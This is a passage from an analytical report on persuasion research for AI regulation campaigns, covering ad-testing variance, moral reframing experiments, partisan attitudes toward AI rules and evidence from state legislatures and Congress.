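| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The ads differed little in absolute terms, but an ad was often 50% better or worse than average. Hewitt and colleagues then tried to predict which ads would do best. Research assistants rated the ads on features that academics and campaign professionals consider important, such as positive or negative tone, appeals to anger or enthusiasm, the use of facts and who delivered the message.

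Almost no ad feature worked consistently, and what worked in 2018 often did not work in 2020. In 39 sets of comparisons across elections, only one feature had a significant effect in the same direction every time the researchers tested it. "Pushier" ads did more to improve people's opinions of a candidate in both groups of 2020 elections, but they were not consistently better at winning votes. This result is hard to use because the assistants often disagreed about which ads were pushy. Together, the main features explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on voting intention, depending on the election.

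The researchers did not compare moral appeals with economic ones, and they left out ads about issues, so their results don't rule out a consistent advantage for one kind of value. But the results do make it less likely that a simple rule such as "talk about fairness" will hold from one year to the next. Whether an ad was about decency, which is close to a moral theme, also did not consistently predict its success.

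The variation between ads also creates a problem for experiments on AI messages. Suppose the average message raises support for testing by two points and the standard deviation between messages is about half that, as in the archive. Even if fairness and prosperity messages are equally good on average, one fairness message and one prosperity message will typically differ by about a point because one is better written or has a better example. With a million participants, researchers could measure that difference precisely and still wrongly attribute it to the values.

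The solution is to test many messages of each kind. The earlier sample-size formula works here too, with messages in place of people:

$$k \approx \frac{16\,\tau^2}{\delta^2} \text{ messages per value,}$$

where *τ* is the standard deviation between messages and *δ* is the true difference between the two values. With *τ* at one point, detecting a one-point advantage for fairness takes 16 messages of each kind, and detecting a half-point advantage takes 64. This assumes enough participants to measure each message's effect almost perfectly. Kodapanakkal and colleagues had one cost text for each technology, the FrameWorks Institute had one message for each value and the Seismic Foundation had three for each theme. None of these studies can say much about values in general.

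Swayable similarly argues in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that the average performance of ads on an issue mostly reflects how good the ads were, and that the best ads can persuade on any topic. Swayable sells message tests, so it has an interest in saying this, but the argument applies directly to the Seismic ranking, in which one poor message lowered a theme's average.

Effects in surveys are also much larger than effects in real life, where people ignore ads, forget them or see them next to an opponent's. Hewitt and colleagues use the estimated cost of winning a vote through television advertising to calculate that an ad's effect in the field is roughly a hundredth of its effect in a survey. They assume that the differences between ads shrink in proportion. If so, the message that does best in a good test should still be the best one to use, but a five-point gain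 in a survey would probably mean a much smaller gain in public support.

### Do present harms and catastrophic risks compete for attention?

Arguments for the same rule can also compete with each other. If talk of extinction reduced concern about bias or job loss, campaigners would have to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi tested for this effect in experiments and found no consistent sign of it. They also found that people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich announcement that public debate about the two "shouldn't be 'either-or'". This weakens the practical case for dropping catastrophic risk from a campaign, since mentioning it may do little harm even if people find it the least compelling theme when they have to choose.

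The script that Engagious recommends after its July and August 2026 focus groups includes both. It begins with present problems, moves on to the Hugging Face break-in, then turns to possible catastrophes, and ends with specific policies. The consultants had planned to start with present harms so that listeners would trust what came next, but they had not expected to need a real example as well.

Most participants had not heard of the incident before the session, although it had been in the news. Real events may therefore do little to raise public concern unless someone explains them, though news coverage is sometimes enough. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that worldwide Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through several prominent warnings about extinction and an international summit on AI safety, then rose in August 2025 after reports about a 16-year-old who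 had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. People who search for AI regulation don't necessarily support it, and searches can jump for many reasons, but the contrast suggests that a specific victim attracts more attention than a statement by experts.

Participants found catastrophe more plausible in the second round, but the focus groups can't show how much of this was due to the incident, because the consultants also changed the script between rounds. They acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and they called AI dehumanizing instead of saying it makes people dumber. Either change could have made the script more convincing. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened. This mainly measures how people feel about each line, not whether they will later support a rule. In the discussion that follows, a few confident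 speakers can influence everyone else. Engagious does not report how many people took part.

The script against AI safety rules did poorly, but that may be because people disbelieved its promises rather than because they value prosperity less than safety. In the weighted sum, a promise that nobody believes leaves the score *v* unchanged, however much weight people give to wealth. A more modest economic argument, such as the cost of compliance for a small local firm, might have done better.

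The incident may also have made the Seismic ranking out of date. Participants ranked existential risk last in October 2025, when campaigners had no such example to cite. A new ranking could include both an abstract warning about extinction and one that begins with the incident. If the second ranked much higher, existential risk probably came last in 2025 because campaigners lacked a concrete example, not because of the theme itself.

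## Does the best appeal depend on the audience's own values and politics?

People with different values and politics see AI differently, so advocates might offer conservatives a patriotic argument for AI rules and liberals an argument about fairness. Matching arguments to audiences this way has worked on some other political issues, but not reliably. The closest attempts with AI failed, though they tried to persuade conservatives to accept AI, not to support regulating it.

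### Who supports AI rules?

In spring 2021, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 master's students in computing for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023). They measured individualism (the view that people should look after themselves without interference from society), egalitarianism (a preference for more equality between groups), general aversion to risk, and techno-scepticism. They also asked respondents whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government".

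A statistical model of the adults' answers explained 20% of the variation in support for government regulation. Removing the links between the four outlooks and people's attitudes to AI reduced this to 8%, while removing the links between perceived benefit and support reduced it only to 19%. Perceived benefit was much more strongly related to whether people wanted AI to be used. The students were keener on using AI than the public, by about a point on a five-point scale, but almost identical in their support for government regulation. These results fit the experiments in which promises about AI's benefits clearly raised support for subsidies but had little effect on support for rules.

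Some of the outlooks' predictive power is less informative than it looks, because the researchers measured techno-scepticism partly by asking whether "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", which is already close to an opinion about AI.

Conservatives saw less benefit in AI and were more hesitant about using it, yet they were less supportive of government regulation. One likely reason is that they distrust the regulator. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national US survey and found that support for slowing AI development or banning some systems was higher among people who trusted the government more and among people who saw more risk in AI. A message that alarms conservatives may therefore not win their support for a rule unless they also believe the government can enforce it competently.

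The pattern is different in Britain. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, found that people with right-wing views were more positive about AI than people with left-wing views, but that both groups supported regulation equally. The left cared more about AI's effect on fairness, while the right was more likely to see benefits such as speed.

In Britain, left and right differed most over using AI to decide who is eligible for welfare and to recognise faces for the police. In the American survey, too, conservatives were more favourable than liberals to AI that predicts crime or controls weapons, although they were warier of AI in general. The example a message uses could therefore matter as much as the value it appeals to. A story about police software may worry liberals and reassure conservatives, even if it is meant to be about fairness.

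Very little research relates the values in Schwartz's theory to attitudes toward AI. For *AI and values*, Kero, Akyürek and Flaßhoff (2024) surveyed 1,025 German internet users in March 2023. People who gave high priority to achievement, power, self-direction, stimulation or pleasure were more positive about AI, and those who gave high priority to tradition were more negative. The researchers report no link for universalism or benevolence. The survey asked about accepting and using AI, not about rules for it, and the American results are a reason not to infer views on one from views on the other.

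The closest evidence on support for AI rules concerns personality. *New Zealanders respond to strict regulation of artificial intelligence* reports that, in a survey with about 48,000 responses, support for strict regulation was higher among people who were more agreeable, more prone to worry, and more honest and humble. Agreeable people tend to be considerate, so this trait overlaps with benevolence, while a tendency to worry is closer to a concern for security. But this evidence is indirect, because values are goals and traits are usual ways of behaving or feeling. No published study seems to have measured both Schwartz's values and support for AI oversight in the same people.

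### Why a correlation doesn't tell campaigners what to say

Even if such a study found that people who care most about universalism also support AI testing most, a fairness message might have no effect on them, because they have probably already thought about fairness. In the weighted sum, they give protection most of the weight before they read the message, so it can add little to that weight.

A correlation can even point campaigners towards the wrong audience. In O'Shaughnessy's survey, egalitarians were more supportive than other people of using AI, including for weapons. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. If they assume that hiring software is fair, they might respond more than anyone to a warning that it is biased, because the warning would be news to them and would make AI look worse on what they care about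 most. A campaigner who saw only the correlation might decide not to give them that warning.

### Moral reframing

Researchers who match messages to audiences usually rely on moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. It holds that people base moral judgements on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals emphasise care and fairness more than conservatives do, and conservatives put more emphasis on the other three. Care and fairness correspond roughly to self-transcendence on Schwartz's circle, while loyalty, authority and purity lie closest to conservation. None of the five is about wealth or success, so research on moral reframing mostly compares fairness with tradition or patriotism. It therefore provides only indirect evidence on how appeals to fairness compare with appeals to prosperity.

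Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer ran the best-known early experiments. In one from 2013, summarised by Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024) in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, a message about cleaning up a contaminated environment made conservatives as pro-environmental as liberals. In 2015, Feinberg and Willer found that conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay people were proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about equality. Liberals became more supportive of military spending after reading that the armed forces help disadvantaged people escape poverty.

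Other researchers have since had some success. In one field experiment, conversations about abortion that drew on each person's own moral values made people more favourable to abortion rights. But Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla list five papers with null or mixed results. Feinberg and Willer reply that a reframed message works only if it stirs the right moral emotions and sounds right to its audience. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because anyone can blame a failure on the wording. A fairer test would check beforehand that the audience finds the message natural and moving.

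One of the mixed results comes from Day and colleagues (2014), who tested whether moral arguments persuade people or only entrench their existing views. Participants read statements about immigration, the environment, markets, social programmes and education, each worded to appeal to one of the five moral foundations, and wrote points in support of them. A control group gave its political opinions before writing. The 569 people in the first experiment wrote in support of conservative positions, such as freer markets, and the 558 in the second wrote in support of liberal ones, such as more economic regulation.

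In the first experiment, arguments from authority and purity made conservatives more conservative, by 0.39 and 0.26 standard deviations. Arguments from care and fairness did not make liberals more conservative, so the arguments seem to have entrenched existing views rather than changed them. In the second experiment, arguments from care and fairness made liberals more liberal, by 0.27 and 0.38 standard deviations, but did not move conservatives. Arguments from loyalty, authority and purity moved the whole sample in a liberal direction by about 0.25, with no significant difference between liberals and conservatives. Matching the argument to the audience's values therefore mattered for conservatives, who responded only to their own side's values, but apparently not for liberals, who responded to both.

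The experiments can't show how much the values added, because writing in support of a position can change people's minds by itself, and no group wrote about the same positions without the moral language. They do suggest the values made some difference, because conservatives wrote just as many points in support of the fairness statements but did not change their views.

### A patriotic case for progressive policies

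*Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer, 2023) reports two larger experiments with 4,138 people in total, the second with a nationally representative sample. Participants read about a fictitious Democratic candidate in the 2020 presidential election who proposed policies to reduce inequality. For some participants, he justified the policies by equality and social justice, and for others, by patriotism, family and tradition. The table shows how many more points of support, out of 100, he received with the patriotic version.

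| Participants | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately conservative | +13 | +10 |
| Moderate | +5 | +4 |
| Moderately liberal | −4 (not significant) | −3 (not significant) |
| Everyone | +5 | +4 |

The patriotic version helped a lot with conservatives and did not clearly hurt with liberals. In the first experiment, it beat a control version without any value language by 6 points, while the equality version did not. Changing the policies themselves from moderate to highly progressive added only 4 points in the first experiment and had no significant effect in the second.

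The evidence that the effect depends on ideology is weaker than it looks in the table. Voelkel and colleagues also converted the answers into yes-or-no choices, which are closer to votes. In three of the four tests, the patriotic version still won more support overall, but its advantage no longer differed significantly between liberals and conservatives. The researchers say their samples may have been too small to detect a difference on these measures.

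Participants were also judging a candidate, and a patriotic speech gives conservatives a reason to think he is like them. Conservatives who read it did rate his values as closer to their own. Patriotic language may build less support for a rule on AI testing, because people would be judging a policy rather than a person, although it could help the legislator who sponsors the rule.

Some participants read another version that emphasised growth and employment. Comparing it with the equality version would have come close to testing a moral appeal against an economic one, but the article focuses on equality and patriotism.

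### An attempt to match messages about AI

*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) reports five studies of Americans' attitudes to AI. In the first, with 400 people, more socially conservative people were less comfortable with AI that diagnoses disease or drives cars. Each standard deviation of conservatism was associated with 0.13 to 0.19 standard deviations less comfort, after adjusting for age, gender, income and education.

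The next two studies suggest that this depends on what the AI does. In the second, 417 people said how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks. Conservatives were less trusting only for tasks with serious consequences, such as flying a plane, and even there the link was tiny (0.04). The analysis also seems to treat each person's 27 answers as coming from different people, which would make the result look more certain than it is. In the third study, of 502 people, the result was clearer. Conservatives saw more risk than liberals did in self-driving cars, but not in AI that recommends music.

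In their fourth study, Castelo and Ward tested moral reframing by having people read one of two arguments for using AI in healthcare. The fairness argument was that AI would give people more equal access to good care, and the purity argument was that it would reduce the number of infected and diseased people. Liberals were more supportive after the fairness argument (7.90 against 7.07). Conservatives were slightly more supportive after the purity argument (6.76 against 6.51), but the difference was far from significant. There was no control group, so it is impossible to tell whether the fairness argument raised liberals' support or the purity argument lowered it.

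Only 54 participants in that comparison were conservatives, about 27 in each group. The study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it would very likely have missed a realistic one. The fifth study was a better test. It recruited 200 conservatives, kept 188, and added tradition and patriotic duty to the purity argument. Support was 6.23 after this argument and 6.26 after one based on fairness and care, a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. That rules out a large advantage for matching, but the study could have missed an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations.

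The five studies measured comfort with AI, trust in it and, in the two reframing studies, support for its use in healthcare, but none measured support for regulation. Castelo and Ward's messages had to overcome conservatives' wariness of AI. An advocate of AI rules could instead build on that wariness with a message about independent testing, but would have to overcome conservatives' doubts about government, which a message about hospitals can mostly avoid.

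No published experiment seems to have tested a morally reframed argument for an AI rule. The closest evidence comes from Engagious' focus groups, where conservatives and liberals reacted somewhat differently to individual lines.

### How much does targeting add?

Even when groups respond differently, sending each its own message may add little. Suppose an audience is split equally among the three ideological groups in the first candidate experiment. Switching everyone from the equality version to the patriotic one would raise average support by 4.7 points. Keeping the equality version for liberals, who seemed to prefer it by 4 points, would raise the gain to 6 points. Targeting would therefore add only 1.3 points over the best single message, and the preference among liberals could be due to chance.

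Ben Tappin and colleagues tested targeting more directly in 2023. Choosing messages based on one characteristic of the recipient worked better than the untargeted strategies, though mainly on one of the two policy issues they studied. Using more characteristics did not help further.

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that when people from opposing groups receive the same information, they usually change their minds in the same direction and by similar amounts, though they still disagree afterwards. If that holds for AI, an argument that makes Democrats more supportive of testing should usually do the same for Republicans, and campaigners would gain more from finding the best argument than from tailoring arguments to different groups.

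Coppock's case is strongest for factual information, and changing the values an argument appeals to might work differently. In Day's second experiment, arguments from loyalty, authority and purity moved both liberals and conservatives, which partly supports Coppock, but fairness arguments moved only liberals. Arguments about AI usually mix facts with values, so it is hard to predict whether they would move both groups or only one.

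### Would advocates use the other side's values?

A reframed message also has to appeal to the people who deliver it. In Feinberg and Willer's 2015 research, fewer than 10% of people who wrote a message for their political opponents appealed to the opponents' values. When the researchers showed people both kinds of message, 64% of liberals thought the reframed one would be more persuasive, and 80% of those said they would use it, which is only about half of all liberals. The equivalent share among conservatives was 80%.

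Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla examined the reasons for this reluctance. They asked 249 American liberals to imagine running a workshop on the environment for conservatives and to choose an opening message. Most (73%) chose the one that appealed to conservative values, mainly because they thought it would work. Those who rejected it wanted to stay true to their own beliefs. Even people who chose the conservative message generally felt better about the liberal one.

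Liberals are also less willing to pass on messages that support progressive causes in conservative moral language. *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026) describes five experiments by Monica Gamez-Djokic and colleagues. In one, 1,468 people read a message against separating immigrant families. Liberals were less willing to support it when it appealed to authority and national integrity than when it appealed to compassion and human rights, and some evidence suggested that they were especially reluctant to support it publicly. Conservatives supported messages for their own causes regardless of which values the messages appealed to.

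Most of these choices were hypothetical, and people may behave differently when a real bill is at stake. Still, a campaign for AI rules that depends on liberal volunteers could find that they won't share the message that best persuades conservatives. Conservative organisations might be better messengers, and Castelo and Ward suggest that reframing could work better from a source conservatives trust.

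### Why differences between groups are so hard to detect

Most of these studies were too small to settle whether liberals and conservatives need different messages. Suppose an experiment has *N* participants, half of them liberal and half conservative, and assigns half of each group to one message and half to another. The average difference between the messages has a standard error of 2/√*N* standard deviations. Each political group contains only *N*/2 people, so the standard error within each group is √2 times as large, or √(8/*N*). To find out whether the groups respond differently, the researcher subtracts one group's result from the other's, which combines the two errors:

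$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{N} + \frac{8}{N}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The difference in effect between the groups has twice the standard error of the average effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting this difference takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, it takes sixteen times as many.

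For example, suppose a patriotic message beats a fairness message by 0.15 standard deviations among conservatives and 0.05 among liberals. The average effect is 0.10, and so is the difference between the groups. If the figures are 0.125 and 0.075, the average is the same but the difference is only 0.05. With 80% power, the required samples are:

| What the study has to detect | Size (standard deviations) | Total participants |
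|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the message | 0.10 | 3,200 |
| Difference between the groups' responses | 0.10 | 12,800 |
| Difference between the groups' responses | 0.05 | 51,200 |

A complete reversal is easier to detect. If conservatives prefer the patriotic message by 0.10 and liberals prefer the fairness message by 0.10, the difference is 0.20, which takes only 3,200 people to detect. An experiment of that size could test the strong claim that what persuades one side puts off the other, but it would take far more people to test whether one side just responds a bit more.

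Comparing many groups produces false positives, as testing many messages does. In their fourth study, Castelo and Ward tested three measures of conservatism, and responses to the messages differed significantly on only one measure (p = 0.043).

Finally, if a message does persuade more Republicans than Democrats, it may be because more Republicans are still unconvinced, not because the message fits their values. At the October 2026 levels of support (86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans), a message that persuaded one in ten of the unconvinced would add 1.4 points among Democrats and 3.2 among Republicans. Detecting even this 1.8-point difference would take a study of nearly 70,000 people.

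## Do legislators respond to these appeals as the public does?

Nobody seems to have tested whether ethical or economic arguments make legislators more likely to support an AI rule. In one large field experiment, US state legislators were as likely to follow up on an email about AI's ethical problems as on one about technological competition. Following up shows interest in the subject but doesn't establish support for a bill. Records of debates and votes are more direct evidence of support, although they can't show which arguments changed anyone's mind.

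### The email experiment

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of all 7,300 or so US state legislators. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Some told a story, some gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each of these three types had one version with an ethical frame and one with a competition frame.

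Schiff and Schiff (2024) report in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that they ran the study in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition error, and another was about growing competition between the United States and China. Every email included an invitation to a webinar for state legislators that December. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

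Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. (The 2024 article gives 30% for stories.) The ethical and competition frames did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff say this was true regardless of party. Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed AI laws, but the researchers could not randomly assign either characteristic.

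The advantage over the control emails is hard to interpret because a story about a wrongful arrest is a more tempting link than an organisation's home page, which may account for some of the 34%. The comparison between the frames avoids this problem because both came with the same kinds of link.

However, engagement does not measure persuasion. A legislator who wants to block AI rules may attend a webinar to prepare for the debate, and in many offices an aide probably did the clicking. Two emails could get the same number of clicks even if they moved opinion in opposite directions, as Battiston's growth and job-loss statements did among the public.

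The competition frame also mixed appeals to dominance, profit and security, as messages about China often do. Each frame had only one story, so a difference in how interesting the stories were could have hidden a difference in the frames' effects.

### How large a difference could the experiment have missed?

An increase of about a third could mean that engagement rose from 3% to 4% or from 30% to 40%, which matters when judging whether the two frames did equally well.

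If the researchers split the offices evenly, about 3,650 received each frame. The margin of error on the difference between the frames was then about 0.05 standard deviations, which is smaller than in most of the experiments on the public. But when few people click, 0.05 standard deviations can be a large share of those who do:

| Average engagement across all emails | Margin of error on the difference between frames (95%) | Margin as a share of average engagement |
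|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±1.0 points | ±20% |
| 10% | ±1.4 points | ±14% |
| 20% | ±1.8 points | ±9% |

The size of the other effects suggests that average engagement was at least 5%. With about 2,400 offices for each type of email, a 28% increase over the control group is significant by an ordinary test only if at least 4.4% of the control group engaged. At that minimum, average engagement across all the emails would be just above 5%. So if the increase was significant and the observed gap between the frames was close to zero, the experiment rules out an advantage of more than about a fifth for either frame. It does not rule out smaller advantages that a campaigner would still want to know about.

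The comparison between the two stories is less precise because only about 1,200 offices received each one. At 10% engagement, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.4 percentage points, nearly a quarter of average engagement.

It is also less certain whether the frames worked equally well in both parties. Comparing how two groups respond doubles the standard error, so at 10% engagement the margin of error is about 2.8 points. The researchers could not have detected a difference if the competition frame had done a point better among Republicans and a point worse among Democrats.

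### Should legislators' own values make a difference?

People who run for office may care more than others about power, the common good, or both. The political scientist James Weinberg has used Schwartz's theory to study the values of British MPs. But as with voters, knowing what politicians value would not show which message persuades them.

Legislators also have reasons to set their own values aside. Suppose a state senator gives her personal view of an AI testing bill 20% of the weight in her decision. The rest goes to what her constituents want, what her party's leaders want and whether technology companies will invest in her state. If a fairness message raises her personal support for the bill by one point, her overall support rises by only 0.2 points. The message could have a larger effect if it convinced her that voters in her district care about fair treatment by AI, even if her own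 values stayed the same.

There is more evidence about legislators' opinions on AI. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report a survey they emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 as a follow-up to the experiment. Only 129 legislative offices took part, and respondents were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The table shows some of the results by party.

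| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal regulation to softer oversight or self-regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use of AI outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |
| Risks of automating labour outweigh the benefits | 30% | 18% |

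Legislators chose between an ethical concern about AI and the view that its benefits for innovation are tremendous and its risks will not be too difficult to address. Most in both parties chose the ethical concern. But with about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the margin of error on a difference between the parties is about 16 points, so they could disagree noticeably about ethical risks without the survey detecting it. The party gaps on formal regulation, police and weapons are too large to be due to chance.

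Liberal and conservative voters differ in much the same ways as Democratic and Republican legislators. As with conservative voters, an ethical message could make Republican legislators more concerned and still leave them opposed to a new regulator. Jacobson and colleagues found that Republicans were about 31 points less supportive than Democrats of increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI.

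Who makes the appeal may matter too. Republicans rated listening to private companies a full standard deviation more important than Democrats did. The parties were about equally willing to listen to academics on AI's ethical implications and on security and economic competitiveness.

### When fairness arguments divide the parties

Jacobson and colleagues also studied the passage of AI regulation in three states between 2019 and 2022. Arguments about racial bias often divided the parties, while general concern about ethics and arguments about privacy and transparency rarely did.

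In 2019, Idaho legislators debated a bill to regulate software that helps courts decide which defendants to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. One opponent denied any such bias, and a representative of the state's defence lawyers said that bail already discriminated against the poor, while bias in algorithms was only "theoretical". The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then began to emphasise that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept the requirement to open it to public inspection, and passed the bill unanimously.

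The legislators had changed the bill as well as the argument for it, so support for the new version doesn't show that transparency persuades Republicans and fairness doesn't. A company can publish its documents much more easily than it can prove that its software is unbiased, so some legislators may have supported the new version because it asked for less.

They also heard from the American Bail Coalition, an effective lobby for bail insurance companies, which lose business when courts release defendants without bail. Its director helped draft the bill and told legislators that transparency was the most important part of it. The coalition's members had a financial reason to make it harder for courts to use the software, whatever they thought about fairness. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union influenced some opponents with a different example, a lawsuit over Idaho's use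 of an algorithm in Medicaid decisions.

The other laws show a similar mixture of influences:

| Law | Main concerns in the debate | What the law required | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Bias, then transparency | Public inspection of pretrial software | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Transparency and privacy | Notice and consent before AI reviews a job interview video | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Racial bias in hiring | Employers that rely only on AI to select interviewees report applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
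| Colorado, 2021 | Racial discrimination in insurance | Insurers test their systems and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Several ethical concerns, including bias | A pause on new facial recognition for police and schools, with interim rules | Republicans split |

Colorado's 2022 facial-recognition law does not fit any simple rule about fairness appeals. Legislators heard evidence of racial bias, and the law was stricter than the state's 2021 insurance law, yet some Republicans who had loudly opposed the insurance law voted for it. One difference is that the 2022 law restricted public bodies rather than private businesses. Another is that six academics testified for it and only two witnesses testified against it, whereas ten insurance associations had opposed the 2021 bill or asked for major changes.

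With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of the argument from the effects of the rule, the lobbyists and the industry. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, so their study leaves out arguments that caused a bill to fail.

The cases are compatible with the email experiment. A Republican legislator can read about a man whom police wrongly arrested without committing to anything, but voting to make employers report applicants' race puts a burden on businesses and takes a position on an issue that already divides the parties. An advocate who wants Republican votes might therefore do better with a moral argument about secrecy or privacy, which would appeal less directly to universalism, than with one about racial equality.

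### What votes on AI bills add

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger set of bills in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*. In an interview for Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Srinivas Parinandi says they found 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022 and examined individual legislators' votes on them. They read each bill and classified it as consumer protection if it aimed to safeguard the public or maintain equality of opportunity, for example by banning algorithms that reject job applicants because of their names.

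Democrats were more likely to support the consumer-protection bills, while there was no clear difference between the parties on the others. Parinandi takes this to mean that both parties support bills meant to promote economic development. But these votes don't show which arguments persuaded legislators, because a bill to attract a data center and a bill to stop biased hiring would divide them differently even if no one argued for or against either.

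AI bills also made less progress when unemployment or inflation was higher, according to the supplement to *Investigating the Politics and Content of U.S. State Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Parinandi suggests that lawmakers feared blame for policies that voters might associate with job losses. If so, economic worries slow all AI legislation, including bills that protect workers. But the data cover only five years, and the pandemic disrupted employment, prices and legislatures at once, so other explanations are just as plausible.

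Parinandi also says that states where Democrats controlled the government were more likely to adopt AI policy. The supplement has weaker evidence for a similar claim about how far bills advanced. The estimate for Democratic control is 0.834 with a standard error of 0.439, which just misses the usual threshold for significance. The average ideology of legislators made no detectable difference.

The parties may have moved further apart since then. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* describes bills from 43 states in 2023 and 2024 and concludes that Republicans tended to favour economic growth and minimal regulation, while Democrats favoured regulation with ethical safeguards. Jacobson and colleagues also think that the early opportunity for bipartisan laws has narrowed, partly because technology companies now coordinate their lobbying more.

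### Does Congress listen only when the public talks about the economy?

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) compared what the public and members of Congress wrote about AI on Twitter between 2017 and 2019. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI from Congress. He used keyword lists to identify tweets about innovation, ethics or international competition, and a tweet could belong to more than one group.

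About 19% of tweets from the public mentioned innovation, 5% mentioned ethics and 4% mentioned competition. In Congress, innovation and ethics each appeared in about 28% of tweets and competition in 13%. Over the three years, the share of congressional tweets about ethics rose from almost nothing to around half, and the share about competition rose to around a quarter.

Schiff then tested whether Congress tweeted more about a subject in weeks when the public did. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in public tweets.

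| Subject | Change in congressional tweets | Extra tweets per week | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | +22% | 1.49 | 0.003 |
| Innovation | +20% | 0.46 | 0.015 |
| Ethics | +13% | 0.26 | 0.149 |
| Competition | +4% | 0.03 | 0.733 |

The study provides some evidence that Congress follows public discussion of innovation, but it doesn't show that Congress ignores public discussion of ethics. His conclusion that the public influences policymakers only when it discusses AI in general or its economic side is therefore too strong. The result for innovation is statistically significant and the result for ethics isn't, but the difference between 20% and 13% could easily be due to chance. Even the estimate for competition is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for innovation.

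The effects are also small in absolute terms, since a 20% increase meant about one extra tweet every two weeks from the whole of Congress. People who use the hashtag #AI are not typical voters, and many probably work in technology or sell it. These users and members of Congress may also have been reacting to the same news. Schiff acknowledges this, but argues that a shared cause should have produced a stronger link in the other direction too. A second model, used to test whether public tweets predicted congressional tweets in later weeks, gave much the same results.

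Attention to ethics grew quickly in Congress but only slightly among the public, from 5–6% of tweets to 8%. Members of Congress may have picked up the subject from journalists, academics or campaign groups rather than from the public. More coverage of AI ethics in the *New York Times* was associated with 14% more congressional tweets about it, but the association was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

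### Ethics in the service of innovation

Politicians can use moral and economic arguments together. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had selected as strategically important. Most came from executive agencies. Innovation appeared in 59 of them, ethics in 57 and international competition in 37. But when he counted how often each theme came up in each document, innovation was the main theme in 40, ethics in 12 and competition in 4.

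Many documents presented ethics as a way to achieve economic goals. The Department of Commerce warned that people who suspect an AI system of bias may be slower to accept it, and a G20 agreement described public trust as necessary for a successful digital economy. This reasoning resembles the argument that testing will help American companies win customers.

The proposals in the documents were mostly conventional economic measures. Four kinds made up 53% of them: cooperation between government and industry, research and wider use of AI, access to data, and training for workers. Concerns such as bias, inequality and human rights made up only about 16% of the problems mentioned. Schiff describes ethics as a layer on top of an existing innovation policy.

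Economic language may have weakened the ethical agenda, as Tom Crompton of WWF-UK might have predicted. If officials value fairness only because it makes people trust AI, they may be satisfied once people trust it, even if it is still unfair. Schiff also considers a more hopeful interpretation, that practical measures such as risk assessments and technical standards turn an abstract moral aim into everyday practice. The documents can't show which interpretation is right because nobody knows what the agencies would have proposed without the economic argument. A single researcher also did all the coding, so someone else might have classified some passages differently.

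### The fight over state AI laws

More recent arguments have been about who should regulate AI. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a measure to stop states from regulating it, but Congress did not enact the ban. Supporters of federal "preemption" (national law that overrides state law) often argue that different rules in every state would burden companies. David Sacks, the investor who argued for cutting red tape, complained of "50 states going in 50 different directions".

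Preemption's supporters have also used arguments about culture and political identity. Consumer Federation of America (2025), a consumer group, quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer's warning that California and New York would promote "European-style technology mandates" and a "woke AI playbook". The title of a House hearing that September contrasted a national strategy with "Californication". These phrases associate state AI rules with the political left and have little to do with costs or growth. They could turn conservative legislators against a rule whatever value its sponsor appeals to.

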